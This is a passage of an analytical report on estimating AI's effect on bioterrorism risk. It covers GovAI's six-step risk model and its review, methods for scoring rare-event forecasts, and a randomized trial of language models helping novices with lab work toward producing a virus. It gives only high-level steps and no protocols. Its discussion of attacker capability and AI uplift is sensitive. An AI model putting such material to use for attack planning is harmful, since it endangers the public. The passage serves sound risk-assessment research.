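TIME treated the missed dates as a reason to be sceptical of the whole survey, because they showed how poorly forecasters understood the speed of AI progress. Taken alone, though, this mistake implies that the 0.3% baseline was too low, since participants had given too little weight to the chance of capable AI by 2028. People who underestimate how soon a model will pass a difficult examination may also overestimate how much it will help a beginner in a laboratory, which could offset the first mistake. The later panel did expect more such help than Parry and colleagues reported from a trial. FRI told TIME that it planned to question the same experts again, which would show whether those who had forecast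 1.5% under this condition accept that figure now that the condition has been met.

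## A risk model with separate steps, reviewed by both groups

Questioning the same experts again could show whether they still accept 1.5%, but not which beliefs led them to it. Suppose one forecaster expects a serious attempt every ten years and gives each attempt a 2% chance of success, while another expects one every hundred years and gives it a 20% chance. Both put the annual risk at 0.2%. If a new AI system raised the chance of success to 40%, the first forecaster's estimate would rise to 4% a year and the second's to 0.4%. Forecasters who agree about today's risk can therefore disagree tenfold about the risk with AI, and others can see why only if the forecasters have written down their estimates for each step.

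Luca Righetti's 2025 report for GovAI splits the risk into separate steps. It covers only epidemics that lone attackers or very small groups deliberately start with a virus they made themselves. An outbreak counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

### The six quantities

Righetti's model multiplies six quantities:

1. the number of people of a given type who could afford the equipment;
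2. the share of them with the laboratory ability to make a known virus;
3. the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles, such as suppliers' checks and the police;
4. the attempt rate, or how many per million try in a given year;
5. the chance that a release becomes an epidemic;
6. the number of deaths in such an epidemic.

He estimated the first four separately for three types of people.

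| Central estimate | Laboratory biology doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford it | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share with the laboratory ability | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Share of those who get past practical obstacles | 65% | 26% or 50% | 26% or 50% |
| Attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
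| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The evidence behind these estimates varies a good deal. The numbers of people are based on degree statistics and wealth data, and the death estimates on the history of natural epidemics. The attempt rates are based on a sparse historical record and judgment.

Laboratory ability was one of the most disputed quantities. Some of the specialists Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed. Persistence also matters. Righetti estimated that of people who spent a month on such a project, about a third would still be working on it after three months and 8% after a year. When he combined survey forecasts of persistence and success, 63% of the graduates' expected successes came from people who kept going for at least a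 year. To raise the graduates' overall success rate by much, an AI system would therefore have to help people who would otherwise give up within three to six months.

For the fifth quantity, Righetti multiplied a 40% chance that a suitable pathogen is already known, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. That gives 16%, which he rounded up to about 20%. In the 2025 survey, answers about whether such a pathogen is known fell into a low cluster and a high one among both experts and superforecasters. Some participants had misread the question, so Righetti gave these answers little weight. Still, the split suggests that each group was divided over a biological question that counting past attacks could not settle.

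### Working out the baseline

GovAI's report puts the number of people who have the ability and could get past the obstacles at about 22,000 with laboratory biology doctorates, 100,000 graduates and 49,000 others. Multiplying each number by its attempt rate gives the expected number of successful releases a year:

22,000 × 0.3 per million = 0.0066

100,000 × 0.03 per million = 0.0030

49,000 × 0.01 per million = 0.0005

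These add up to 0.0101, or about a 1% chance of a release each year. If a fifth of releases become epidemics, the annual risk of an epidemic is about 0.2%.

Righetti's own result is 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. He used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value for each quantity from its plausible range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. The 0.15% appears to be the middle result.

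Most of the difference between 0.2% and 0.15% seems to come from inconsistent values for the third quantity. In the text, Righetti says 50% of capable people without a doctorate would get past the practical obstacles, and the counts of 100,000 and 49,000 fit that figure. The main results tables use 26%, and the summary uses 33%. With 26%, the total number of capable people falls from 171,000 to about 98,000, close to the simulation's 89,000, and the risk comes to 0.15%. The results tables also label this row as the share who would be "caught or otherwise stopped", although the calculation treats it as the share who would not be.

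### Why risk rises less than ability

In Righetti's main AI scenario, a trial finds that the share of graduates who complete a defined laboratory task within three months is ten percentage points higher with AI. AI also helps the graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. The scenario assumes no new safeguards.

Righetti raised the share of people with laboratory ability from 1% to 11% among graduates, from 20% to 40% among people with doctorates, and to 1% among everyone else. He left the third quantity unchanged because he assumed that two effects would roughly cancel out. AI would help with practical obstacles, but the newly capable people would be less exceptional than those who can succeed without AI. He also doubled the attempt rates for graduates and everyone else, because people are more likely to try something they expect to work.

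Multiplying his central estimates, with 26% for the third quantity, gives the following results.

| | Laboratory biology doctorates | Graduates | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable people, baseline | 20,000 | 52,000 | 26,000 | 98,000 |
| Capable people, with AI | 39,000 | 572,000 | 520,000 | 1.13 million |
| Releases per 1,000 years, baseline | 5.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 7.7 |
| Releases per 1,000 years, with AI | 11.7 | 34.3 | 10.4 | 56.4 |

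In Righetti's simulation, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the annual risk of an epidemic rises sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. Risk rises less because nearly all the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try. At the baseline, people with doctorates are a fifth of those who could succeed but account for three-quarters of expected releases. AI only doubles the number of capable people with doctorates, and even after the increase in attempt rates, a capable graduate is a fifth as likely to try as a capable person with a doctorate.

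Much of the sevenfold rise also comes from assuming that attempt rates double. If they stayed the same, the annual risk would reach about 0.7%, less than five times the baseline. A trial of laboratory skill could not test this assumption, because it would not measure whether AI makes people more willing to attack.

The model's estimate of deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti valued each death at $8.75 million, as a US government agency does, and put the increase at about $100 billion a year. In a second scenario, AI or another technology also helps identify a more dangerous pathogen. The annual risk then rises only slightly further, to 1.3%, but estimated deaths reach 52,000 a year, mainly because he assumed that an average epidemic would kill 10 million people instead of 2.5 million.

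GovAI calls these figures "expected deaths", but they seem to be the simulations' medians, not their averages. A few simulated catastrophes can push an average far above the median. The baseline simulations ranged from 146 deaths a year at the 5th percentile to 35,000 at the 95th. If they follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed shape that Righetti used for several of his inputs, their average is roughly 8,000 deaths a year, or four times the published figure. The average in the main AI scenario is also about four times the published figure, so the increase is still sevenfold, but the absolute toll is much higher.

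### How the review worked

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti chose experts he could easily recruit, but he deliberately included people whose published work took different views. The experts included Gary Ackerman, who studies unconventional weapons, and Rocco Casagrande, who owns a consultancy on homeland security. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters because they had given high-quality answers in its 2025 survey. Righetti did not know the superforecasters' views beforehand.

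He advised reviewers to spend about five hours on the task, and paid the experts $1,000 each and the superforecasters $400 each. Reviewers read a draft that explained his reasoning, then gave low and high estimates for each quantity and each type of person. An online version of the model calculated the result implied by their answers, but they could give a different final estimate. Afterwards they saw a summary of everyone's answers and reasons and could revise their own.

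The table shows the medians of their final estimates, with the median low and high estimates (5th and 95th percentiles) in brackets.

| | Righetti | Six experts | All eleven reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual risk, baseline | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) |
| Annual risk, main AI scenario | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Deaths a year, baseline | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
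| Deaths a year, main AI scenario | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

In the second scenario, the median expert estimated an annual risk of 0.8% and 68,000 deaths a year. GovAI's web page for the report presents 0.1% and 0.6% as Righetti's estimates, but these figures match the reviewers' medians rather than his estimates.

GovAI plots the superforecasters' medians in charts and describes them as similar to the experts'. The experts' medians and the combined medians also limit what the superforecasters' medians can be, because the median of a combined group always lies between the medians of its two parts. The experts' median baseline risk was 0.2% and the combined median was 0.1%, so the superforecasters' median must have been about 0.1% or lower. By the same reasoning, their median for deaths was at most about 2,000 a year at the baseline and at least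 about 8,000 a year in the main AI scenario.

The superforecasters' median for deaths therefore rose at least fourfold with AI, while the experts' rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. With groups this small, one person's answer could produce that difference. The experts' medians also do not fit together well, since their median for annual risk tripled while their median for deaths rose by less than half. Even so, the superforecasters in this review do not appear to have been less willing than the experts to think AI would make a difference.

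### Where the reviewers disagreed

Opinions varied more within each group than between the experts and the superforecasters. On several quantities, one reviewer's lowest estimate was higher than another's highest. The group medians were much closer together, and both were close to Righetti's estimates.

The superforecasters did differ slightly from Righetti on the attempt rate, giving higher estimates than his for all three types of people. For graduates, the median superforecaster's range was 0.01 to 1 attempt per million people a year, about three times as high as his. The bottom of that range is roughly the rate that past cases suggest, so the median superforecaster treated the historical record as close to a minimum. This is evidence against the view that superforecasters only extrapolate from the history of terrorism. However, the difference is small compared with the uncertainty, and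 these five superforecasters were chosen partly for the quality of their survey answers.

If the superforecasters gave higher attempt rates than the experts but a baseline risk that was no higher, something else must have lowered their total. They may have been more doubtful that people could make a virus or that it would spread, or they may have adjusted the model's result downward in their final estimates. They did think somewhat fewer people outside the two educated groups could afford an attempt, but that group contributes too little to the baseline risk to explain much.

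Splitting the forecast also shows that the experts disagreed with Righetti about how many people AI would make capable. Their median rose from 75,000 to 350,000, far below his 981,000. Because the scenario fixed the graduates' gain in the laboratory task, the experts must have had doubts about something else, such as the practical obstacles or how much AI would help people other than the graduates. One reviewer wrote that the cost of materials and equipment would limit any increase. Another wrote, "I don't see an AI solving the technical problems for a lone wolf actor." A third thought AI might have a stronger effect than others expected.

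Reviewers also disagreed about who is most likely to attempt an attack. Several thought people with technical degrees are less likely to become radicalised, partly because they tend to be financially successful, while others argued the opposite. One objected to Righetti's assumption that people without a science degree have an attempt rate 30 times lower than people with laboratory biology doctorates.

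This dispute matters because the estimated effect of AI depends less on how common attempts are than on whether the people who gain the ability are as likely to use it as those who already have it. If every attempt rate in the model were ten times too high, correcting them would cut the risk tenfold both with and without AI, and AI would still multiply the risk by seven. But if all three types of people were equally likely to try at the baseline, the elevenfold rise in capable people would by itself raise the risk elevenfold. Righetti's doubling of the attempt rates for people without doctorates would then bring the increase to more than twentyfold.

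### How much the agreement shows

The reviewers read Righetti's estimates before giving their own. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, could therefore have brought the two groups' medians closer to his and to each other. Righetti acknowledged that the reviewers had more information than participants in the larger survey but were also more exposed to his views. Anchoring is a less likely explanation for the wide spread of individual answers, so the evidence that opinions varied greatly within each group is stronger than the evidence that the group medians agreed. With only eleven reviewers, small differences between the groups also mean little.

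The model also covers only one kind of attacker. It leaves out governments, larger organisations such as Aum Shinrikyo, people who steal a pathogen, and laboratory accidents, so Righetti suggested treating its results as a lower bound on total biological risk. He thought the exclusion of accidents might partly explain why his baseline is half the 0.3% in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. However, his threshold of 10,000 deaths is a tenth of the survey's, which should make his figure higher. The two figures are close, but they measure such different things that each only weakly supports the other.

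The model also omits the step in which an epidemic goes on to kill almost everyone. That step accounted for most of the hundredfold gap on extinction that Williams reported from the 2022 tournament, so the similar medians in this review are not evidence that the two groups had come to agree about extinction.

Multiplying uncertain quantities also makes the result more uncertain. If two quantities could each be ten times higher or lower than the best guess, and their errors are independent, their product could be about 26 times higher or lower. The reviewers' ranges widened similarly. Their median low and high estimates differed by a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the annual risk and a thousand for deaths.

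### The dispute over quantifying terrorism risk

Some critics doubt that multiplying probabilities is a sound way to study terrorism. Engineers developed quantitative risk assessment for systems such as machines, which don't adapt to safeguards, whereas attackers can learn which routes are guarded and choose another. GovAI's report cites *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysis*, a paper by Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox. Righetti's model allows for some adaptation by raising the attempt rate when success becomes more likely, but he chose the size of that increase himself. The model also cannot show whether stopping one kind of attack would lead people to try another.

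Another objection is that the result depends too heavily on who chooses the inputs. Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models to study nuclear terrorism and reached very different conclusions. Cognitive biases can also distort estimates of low probabilities, as Gregory Koblentz has pointed out for terrorism with unconventional weapons.

The number of steps can also bias the estimate. People who estimate a chain of probabilities often forget that anyone who reaches a later step has already succeeded at the earlier ones. If a tenth of people could do the laboratory work and a tenth could avoid the police, multiplying gives 1%. But if the same skilled and careful people could do both, the share who could do both is 10%. Righetti warned reviewers about this error and raised his own estimate of the chance of overcoming the practical obstacles to correct for it. Several reviewers still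 found that probability hard to use, and one wrote that laboratory and practical success were "too intertwined" to separate.

Righetti replied that companies and governments have to decide how to respond to AI systems' test results anyway, and that a simple model at least makes their assumptions visible. He also drew on earlier recommendations that such analysis should keep the model simple, explain the threat in words alongside the numbers, and include a range of expert opinion. Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn, two specialists in risk analysis, recommended a "semi-quantitative" approach of this kind because terrorist attacks are rare.

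This reply is a better defence of the separate steps than of the final percentage. When Bunn and Mueller disagree, a reader can compare their inputs and see where they differ. The same comparison in Righetti's review revealed the disputes over who would make an attempt and how many people AI would make capable. The annual risk of 0.15% is much harder to defend, since the attempt rate for graduates alone ranges from 0.003 to 0.3 per million, and the result depends on where the true value lies in that hundredfold range.

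## Forecasts that have come due, and what scores can show about rare events

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, was the first study of whose forecasts in the 2022 tournament were closer to what happened. It covered the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. These questions dealt with biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

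### The first 38 results

The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own subject. It reported accuracy in standard deviations, a measure of how widely participants' scores varied. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone 0.18 standard deviations above the middle of the field is more accurate than 57% of it. Superforecasters and these experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

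This comparison is fairer to experts than one that asks a specialist on one region about another region's currency. Superforecasters with no training in a subject matched the specialists on questions up to three years ahead. This counts in the superforecasters' favour, but it gives no reason to prefer their forecasts to the specialists'.

The two groups did differ on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result that occurred. The first three rows are language model tests of competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and reading comprehension of long texts.

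| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four results depended on how fast language models would improve, so they are closer to one test than to four independent tests. A single result at the average probabilities favours the experts by only 2.5 to 1, whereas four independent tests would favour them by about 65 to 1.

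Superforecasters had also underestimated AI progress elsewhere. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters expected too little progress at first. By the second year the AI experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. Both groups in FRI's 2025 survey also forecast dates for the virology test that were years too late.

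On climate technology, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress, and the experts' errors were larger. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

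The experts expected faster technical change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, and their forecasts were more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Two fields are too few to establish a pattern, but the accuracy of the experts' higher figures for engineered pathogens may depend on whether biotechnology advances more like language models or more like carbon capture.

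FRI's summary contains no separate score for the biological questions, and a good score on them would mean little. Individual participants failed to beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. FRI attributed this partly to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not happen. For a question about an attack that never happens, the no-change rule gives a forecast of 0%, which gets a perfect score.

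Participants' accuracy was unrelated to how much long-run risk they saw. One likely reason is that worried and unworried participants gave similar answers to many of the short-run questions, so the outcomes of those questions could not favour either group.

### Warnings of an attack, 2005 to 2010

The deadlines for an older set of expert forecasts have all passed. In 2004 and 2005 Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questions to 132 specialists in non-proliferation and national security, and 85 replied. Their median probability of a "major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" was 10% within five years and 20% within ten (Lugar, 2005, *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*). The averages were higher, at 19.7% and 32.6%, because a few people gave very high answers.

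*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that none of the biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological attacks in the survey had taken place in almost two decades.

A decade without the event does not refute experts who gave it a 30% chance, because they also gave a 70% chance that it wouldn't happen. A rival who had said 3% would have given the quiet decade a 97% chance, so the result favours the rival by 97 to 70, or about 1.4 to 1. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally credible should now give the rival a 58% chance of being right. Testing a forecaster who says 30% requires many such forecasts, about three in ten of which should come true if the forecaster is well calibrated.

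The same quiet decade is much stronger evidence against some individual answers. Four of the 79 people who answered the ten-year question put the risk at 97% or more, which left at most a 3% chance of the outcome that occurred.

The other three kinds of attack provide a little more evidence. Lugar suggested that the survey's answers implied a combined risk as high as 70% over ten years, which leaves a 30% chance of no attack. Someone who had put the combined risk at 10% would have given that outcome a 90% chance, three times as high. The experts were probably too pessimistic, but a ratio of 3 to 1 falls well short of proving it.

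Readers can easily expect too much of such forecasts. Lugar's combined figure for a disaster within five years was at most 50%, so by the experts' own estimates, five years without one were at least as likely as not. But in Arms Control Wonk (2009), a commentator noted that four years had passed without a disaster and thought 2010 would have to be a terrible year for the five-year estimates to be valid.

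The survey has weaknesses regardless of how its forecasts turn out. Lugar did not define "major" or "numerous", so it is unclear whether something like the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, would have counted. His charts also put every answer above zero and below 10% into one bar, so readers cannot tell an answer of 9% from one of 0.1%. As Booker and colleagues pointed out, this hides the very low answers, which are of most interest.

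Lugar said plainly that the survey was not a scientific poll, but Booker and colleagues found that most of the documents that later cited it left out this warning. A list of these citations from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) includes one that reported the figures as probabilities of an attack on the United States, although Lugar had asked about attacks anywhere in the world.

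A US commission on weapons of mass destruction, led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, accepted in its December 2008 report that terrorists' biological capabilities were still rudimentary. In January 2010 it said again that an attack that would "fundamentally change the character of life for the world's democracies" was highly likely within four years. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Biological Threats* (2010) reported and disputed the claim, and no such attack occurred in those four years.

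The commission's forecast can't be scored exactly because "highly likely" is not a number. If the commission meant 80%, the quiet period favours a sceptic who said 5% by 95 to 20, or nearly 5 to 1. Simply adding this evidence to the evidence from the Lugar survey would count the same quiet years twice, because the commission's four years fall almost entirely within the survey's ten.

Both forecasts were also calls to action. Lugar wanted governments to do more against proliferation, and 66 of the 84 experts who answered a question about spending said their own country spent too little. The commission wanted more vaccines and other medical defences. People who want governments to act have a reason to choose a high figure. A warning can also prevent the event it describes, and then it looks wrong even though it was right at the time.

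These forecasts also provide little evidence about biologists, because Lugar chose people he knew and valued from diplomacy, intelligence, the military and arms control. According to Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat*, a later Delphi study of 59 experts found that those trained as biological scientists often considered the use of biological weapons less likely than the other participants did.

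### Scoring a forecast near zero

A few decades can begin to test a forecast of 20% per decade. The forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey were much smaller. The experts' median was 0.3% for a single year, and 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Suppose one forecaster says 0.3% every year, another says 1.5%, and a third says 0%. For yes-or-no questions, many people square only the error on the event itself, which gives half the Brier score defined earlier. On that scale, where lower is better, the three forecasters would score as follows.

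| Forecast for the year | Score if there is no epidemic | Score if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3% | 0.000009 | 0.994 |
| 1.5% | 0.000225 | 0.970 |

In a year without an epidemic, the forecaster who said 0.3% gets a better Brier score than the one who said 1.5%, by 0.000216. If an epidemic occurs, the forecaster who said 1.5% does better by 0.024, which is as much as the other gains in 110 years without one. A single epidemic could therefore reverse a ranking that had held for a century.

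A likelihood ratio makes better use of the outcomes. A quiet year is 1.2% more probable under the lower forecast, while a year with an epidemic is five times as probable under the higher one. If the true yearly risk is p and the rival forecast is q, each year adds on average this much evidence for the truth, measured in natural logarithms:

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Odds of 20 to 1 have a natural logarithm of about 3. If the true risk is 1.5%, each year adds 0.0122, and the average evidence reaches 20 to 1 after about 245 years. If the true risk is 0.3%, each year adds 0.0072, and it takes about 415 years. That is longer than the 250 consecutive years without an epidemic that would give the same odds, because a risk of 0.3% will probably produce at least one epidemic in four centuries, which would count against the correct forecast. Both calculations assume that the risk stays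 constant for hundreds of years, but the dispute is about whether AI is changing it now.

The Brier score also barely penalizes forecasters who are certain that epidemics never happen. If the true risk is 0.3% a year, a forecaster who always says 0% averages a score of 0.003000, and one who knows the true risk averages 0.002991, a difference of 0.000009.

The logarithmic score, another common measure, is much harsher. It is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so anyone who had said 0% would receive an infinite penalty if an epidemic occurred. Someone who had said one in a million would score −13.8, compared with −5.8 for someone who had said 0.3%. Their Brier scores would differ by less than 0.01. But if no epidemic occurred, their logarithmic scores would also be nearly the same.

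Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about whose extinction forecasts were better. In a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considered the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.4% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. Survival would favour the superforecasters by 99.6 to 97, or about 1.03 to 1. For engineered pathogens the ratio would be even closer to 1. Alexander thought this also answered a common worry that incentives distort forecasts, since nobody could gain much money or reputation by misstating such a small probability.

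Asking about many rare events at once could shorten the wait. Three hundred independent questions with similar probabilities could provide as much evidence in one year as a single question does in 300. But a good record on dam failures and bank collapses would show that a forecaster handles small probabilities well in general, not whether they understand how epidemics start.

### Rewarding people for predicting one another

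For tournament questions about years after 2030, FRI used a method called reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and were rewarded for predicting other participants' answers.

The idea is that skilled forecasters' answers contain information about the truth. Predicting the answers of well-informed people requires studying the same evidence they will, which is much the same work as predicting the event. Forecasters can also receive their reward within months.

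A participant who believed that a risk was 5% but expected superforecasters to say 0.5% could enter both figures honestly. The reciprocal score would depend only on the second figure, so stating an unusual opinion would not affect it, even if the opinion was right.

Alexander wrote that past experiments had validated the method. In a post written with FRI, Rose Hadshar cited evidence that people who score well under the method also tend to be accurate on short-range questions, but she thought it unclear whether the same is true of long-range questions.

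The objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards shared error. If everyone overlooks the same danger, whoever best predicts the mistaken forecasts gets the highest score. On the Mathematical Olympiad question, for example, a participant who predicted that superforecasters would say 2.3% would have earned an excellent reciprocal score, even though 2.3% proved to be a poor forecast.

In Hadshar's figures for AI, people with high reciprocal scores gave much lower risk estimates. The median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the best-scoring fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. Among the best-scoring fifth of experts it was 0.24%, compared with 3% among all experts. The experts' median was therefore about eight times the superforecasters' overall, but less than three times as high among the best scorers.

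This could mean that better judges see less danger and agree more, but the top fifth of experts was only five people. People who know what others think may also hold conventional opinions, which would make high scorers resemble one another whether or not those opinions were right. Hadshar noted that superforecasters may also simply know one another's views, since they are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together. Their advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, and they were no better than experts at predicting experts.

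The resolved questions weaken the case for giving high scorers extra weight. Participants' accuracy against real outcomes was unrelated to their estimates of long-run risk, but their skill at predicting other participants' answers was related to those estimates. If both scores measured the same ability, they should have had a similar relationship to the risk estimates.

### Whether the skill carries over

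The case for trusting superforecasters on biological risk starts with the habits that made them accurate on other subjects, such as assigning probabilities and revising them. Hadshar suggested that they may also be less prone to groupthink than people who share a profession. The 2025 results support part of this argument, because a group that FRI had selected largely for success in geopolitics forecast about as well as specialists in energy and weapons. Alexander observed that superforecasters and experts used past data sensibly and reached similar answers where the data were clear, as with ordinary epidemics or declared health emergencies, but disagreed about events that had never happened.

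Critics argue that superforecasters' records are not useful for judging forecasts of rare events. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that superforecasters are defined by past results and make up about 1.5% of a group of volunteers. Tournament questions also have to be clear enough to score, such as whether a named country will enter a recession within a year, but real decisions are rarely so clear-cut. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who have criticised forecasts of extinction from AI, argue that nobody can measure forecasting skill for unique or rare events.

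The arithmetic of scoring supports the critics. If a forecaster says 0.01% whenever the true probability is 1%, the hundredfold error worsens the average score by only about 0.0001 a question. Superforecasters' lead over other participants in the second year of the Good Judgment Project was hundreds of times larger. Scores of this kind can identify people who can tell 20% from 60%, but hardly those who can tell 1% from 0.01%, which is the gap between the two groups' forecasts of extinction from engineered pathogens.

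Tournaments may teach forecasters to doubt predictions of upheaval, a habit that fails on such questions. Most proposed upheavals don't happen within a year, so people who doubt them score well. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in 2022 and was more concerned about AI than most, wrote that many of his fellow superforecasters suspected the recent progress in AI was hype like that which had disappointed people before. Sceptics also recalled other technologies that had changed the economy less than their promoters predicted. Such doubt is right far more often than it is wrong, but it doesn't help forecasters recognise a technology that breaks the pattern. The forecasts for AI tests and the Olympiad look like failures of this kind.

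Defenders of the superforecasters can answer that nearly all of this applies to experts too. Nobody has tested the experts on rare events either, and most of them have no scored record on common ones. Their public warnings about biological attacks between 2005 and 2010 overstated the risk, if anything. McCluskey also doubted the experts' expertise, and noticed nobody with substantial knowledge of machine learning among those he met. He thought the experts knew their fields better than journalists or politicians do, but expected their forecasts to be perhaps only slightly better than random guesses. He knew only a small part of the field, and his remarks concern AI, so they are weak evidence about the biorisk experts.

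Another option is to combine everyone's forecasts instead of choosing between groups. FRI found that the median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a gain more than five times as large as the gap between the groups. However, FRI found only weak evidence that even the combined forecasts beat the no-change rule, and they did not beat the rule that extended trends.

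When two groups' forecasts differ a hundredfold, the combined estimate depends as much on the method of combining them as on the forecasts. In the closing survey on extinction from pathogens, the median of all the answers would be close to the superforecasters' 0.01%, only because they outnumbered the biorisk experts by about ten to one. Averaging the two group medians gives about 0.5%, and their geometric mean, which treats a tenfold difference in either direction alike, gives 0.1%. The resolved questions can't show which method is best for an event this rare.

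*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tracking how well different kinds of forecaster do on intermediate questions that indicate where a long-run trend is heading, but says that extending this to distant questions is an open problem. The tournament's next large group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1. The biological questions for that year look less useful for comparing the two groups. Both expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030, so the actual count will not favour either group.

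## A randomized trial, and how well each group predicted it

In 2025 Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, tested whether language models help untrained people with laboratory work. Before the results were known, FRI asked superforecasters and experts to predict them. Their forecasts could be checked within months.

### How the trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial, run from June to August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it with the latest models from Anthropic,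 Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included o3, which had matched the top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so refusals are unlikely to explain a poor result.

Participants worked alone in four-hour sessions, five days a week. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to find out which methods and materials to use. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial also included a warm-up exercise and a measurement task. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers announced in advance that their main measure would be the share of each group that completed all three core tasks.

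The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, was one of the funders. According to Hong and colleagues, funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

### What happened

Four of the 77 people with models completed the three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 people without them (6.6%). If models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the group with models would occur by chance about three times in four.

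With so few finishers, the result is also compatible with the models having helped a good deal. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. Two more finishers in the group with models would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Hong and colleagues calculated that, given the 6.6% success rate observed without models, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise the rate to about 17%.

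The models look more helpful when the tasks are considered separately. People who had them did better at four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. People with models did slightly worse at assembling DNA (16% versus 18%). Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

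To use this extra information, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. They estimated that access to language models multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model's assumptions hold) of 0.74 to 2.62. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had announced beforehand. The most reasonable reading is that the language models of mid-2025 probably helped a little and that a very large effect is unlikely.

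Success was concentrated in a few people. If the three core tasks had been independent, multiplying their success rates would give 2.0% of the group with models completing all three, and 1.2% of the group without. The actual figures were about three times as high with models and six times as high without. Righetti had warned his reviewers against the error of multiplying the rates. The rules explain part of the gap, because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, but some novices were also evidently much better than others at every task.

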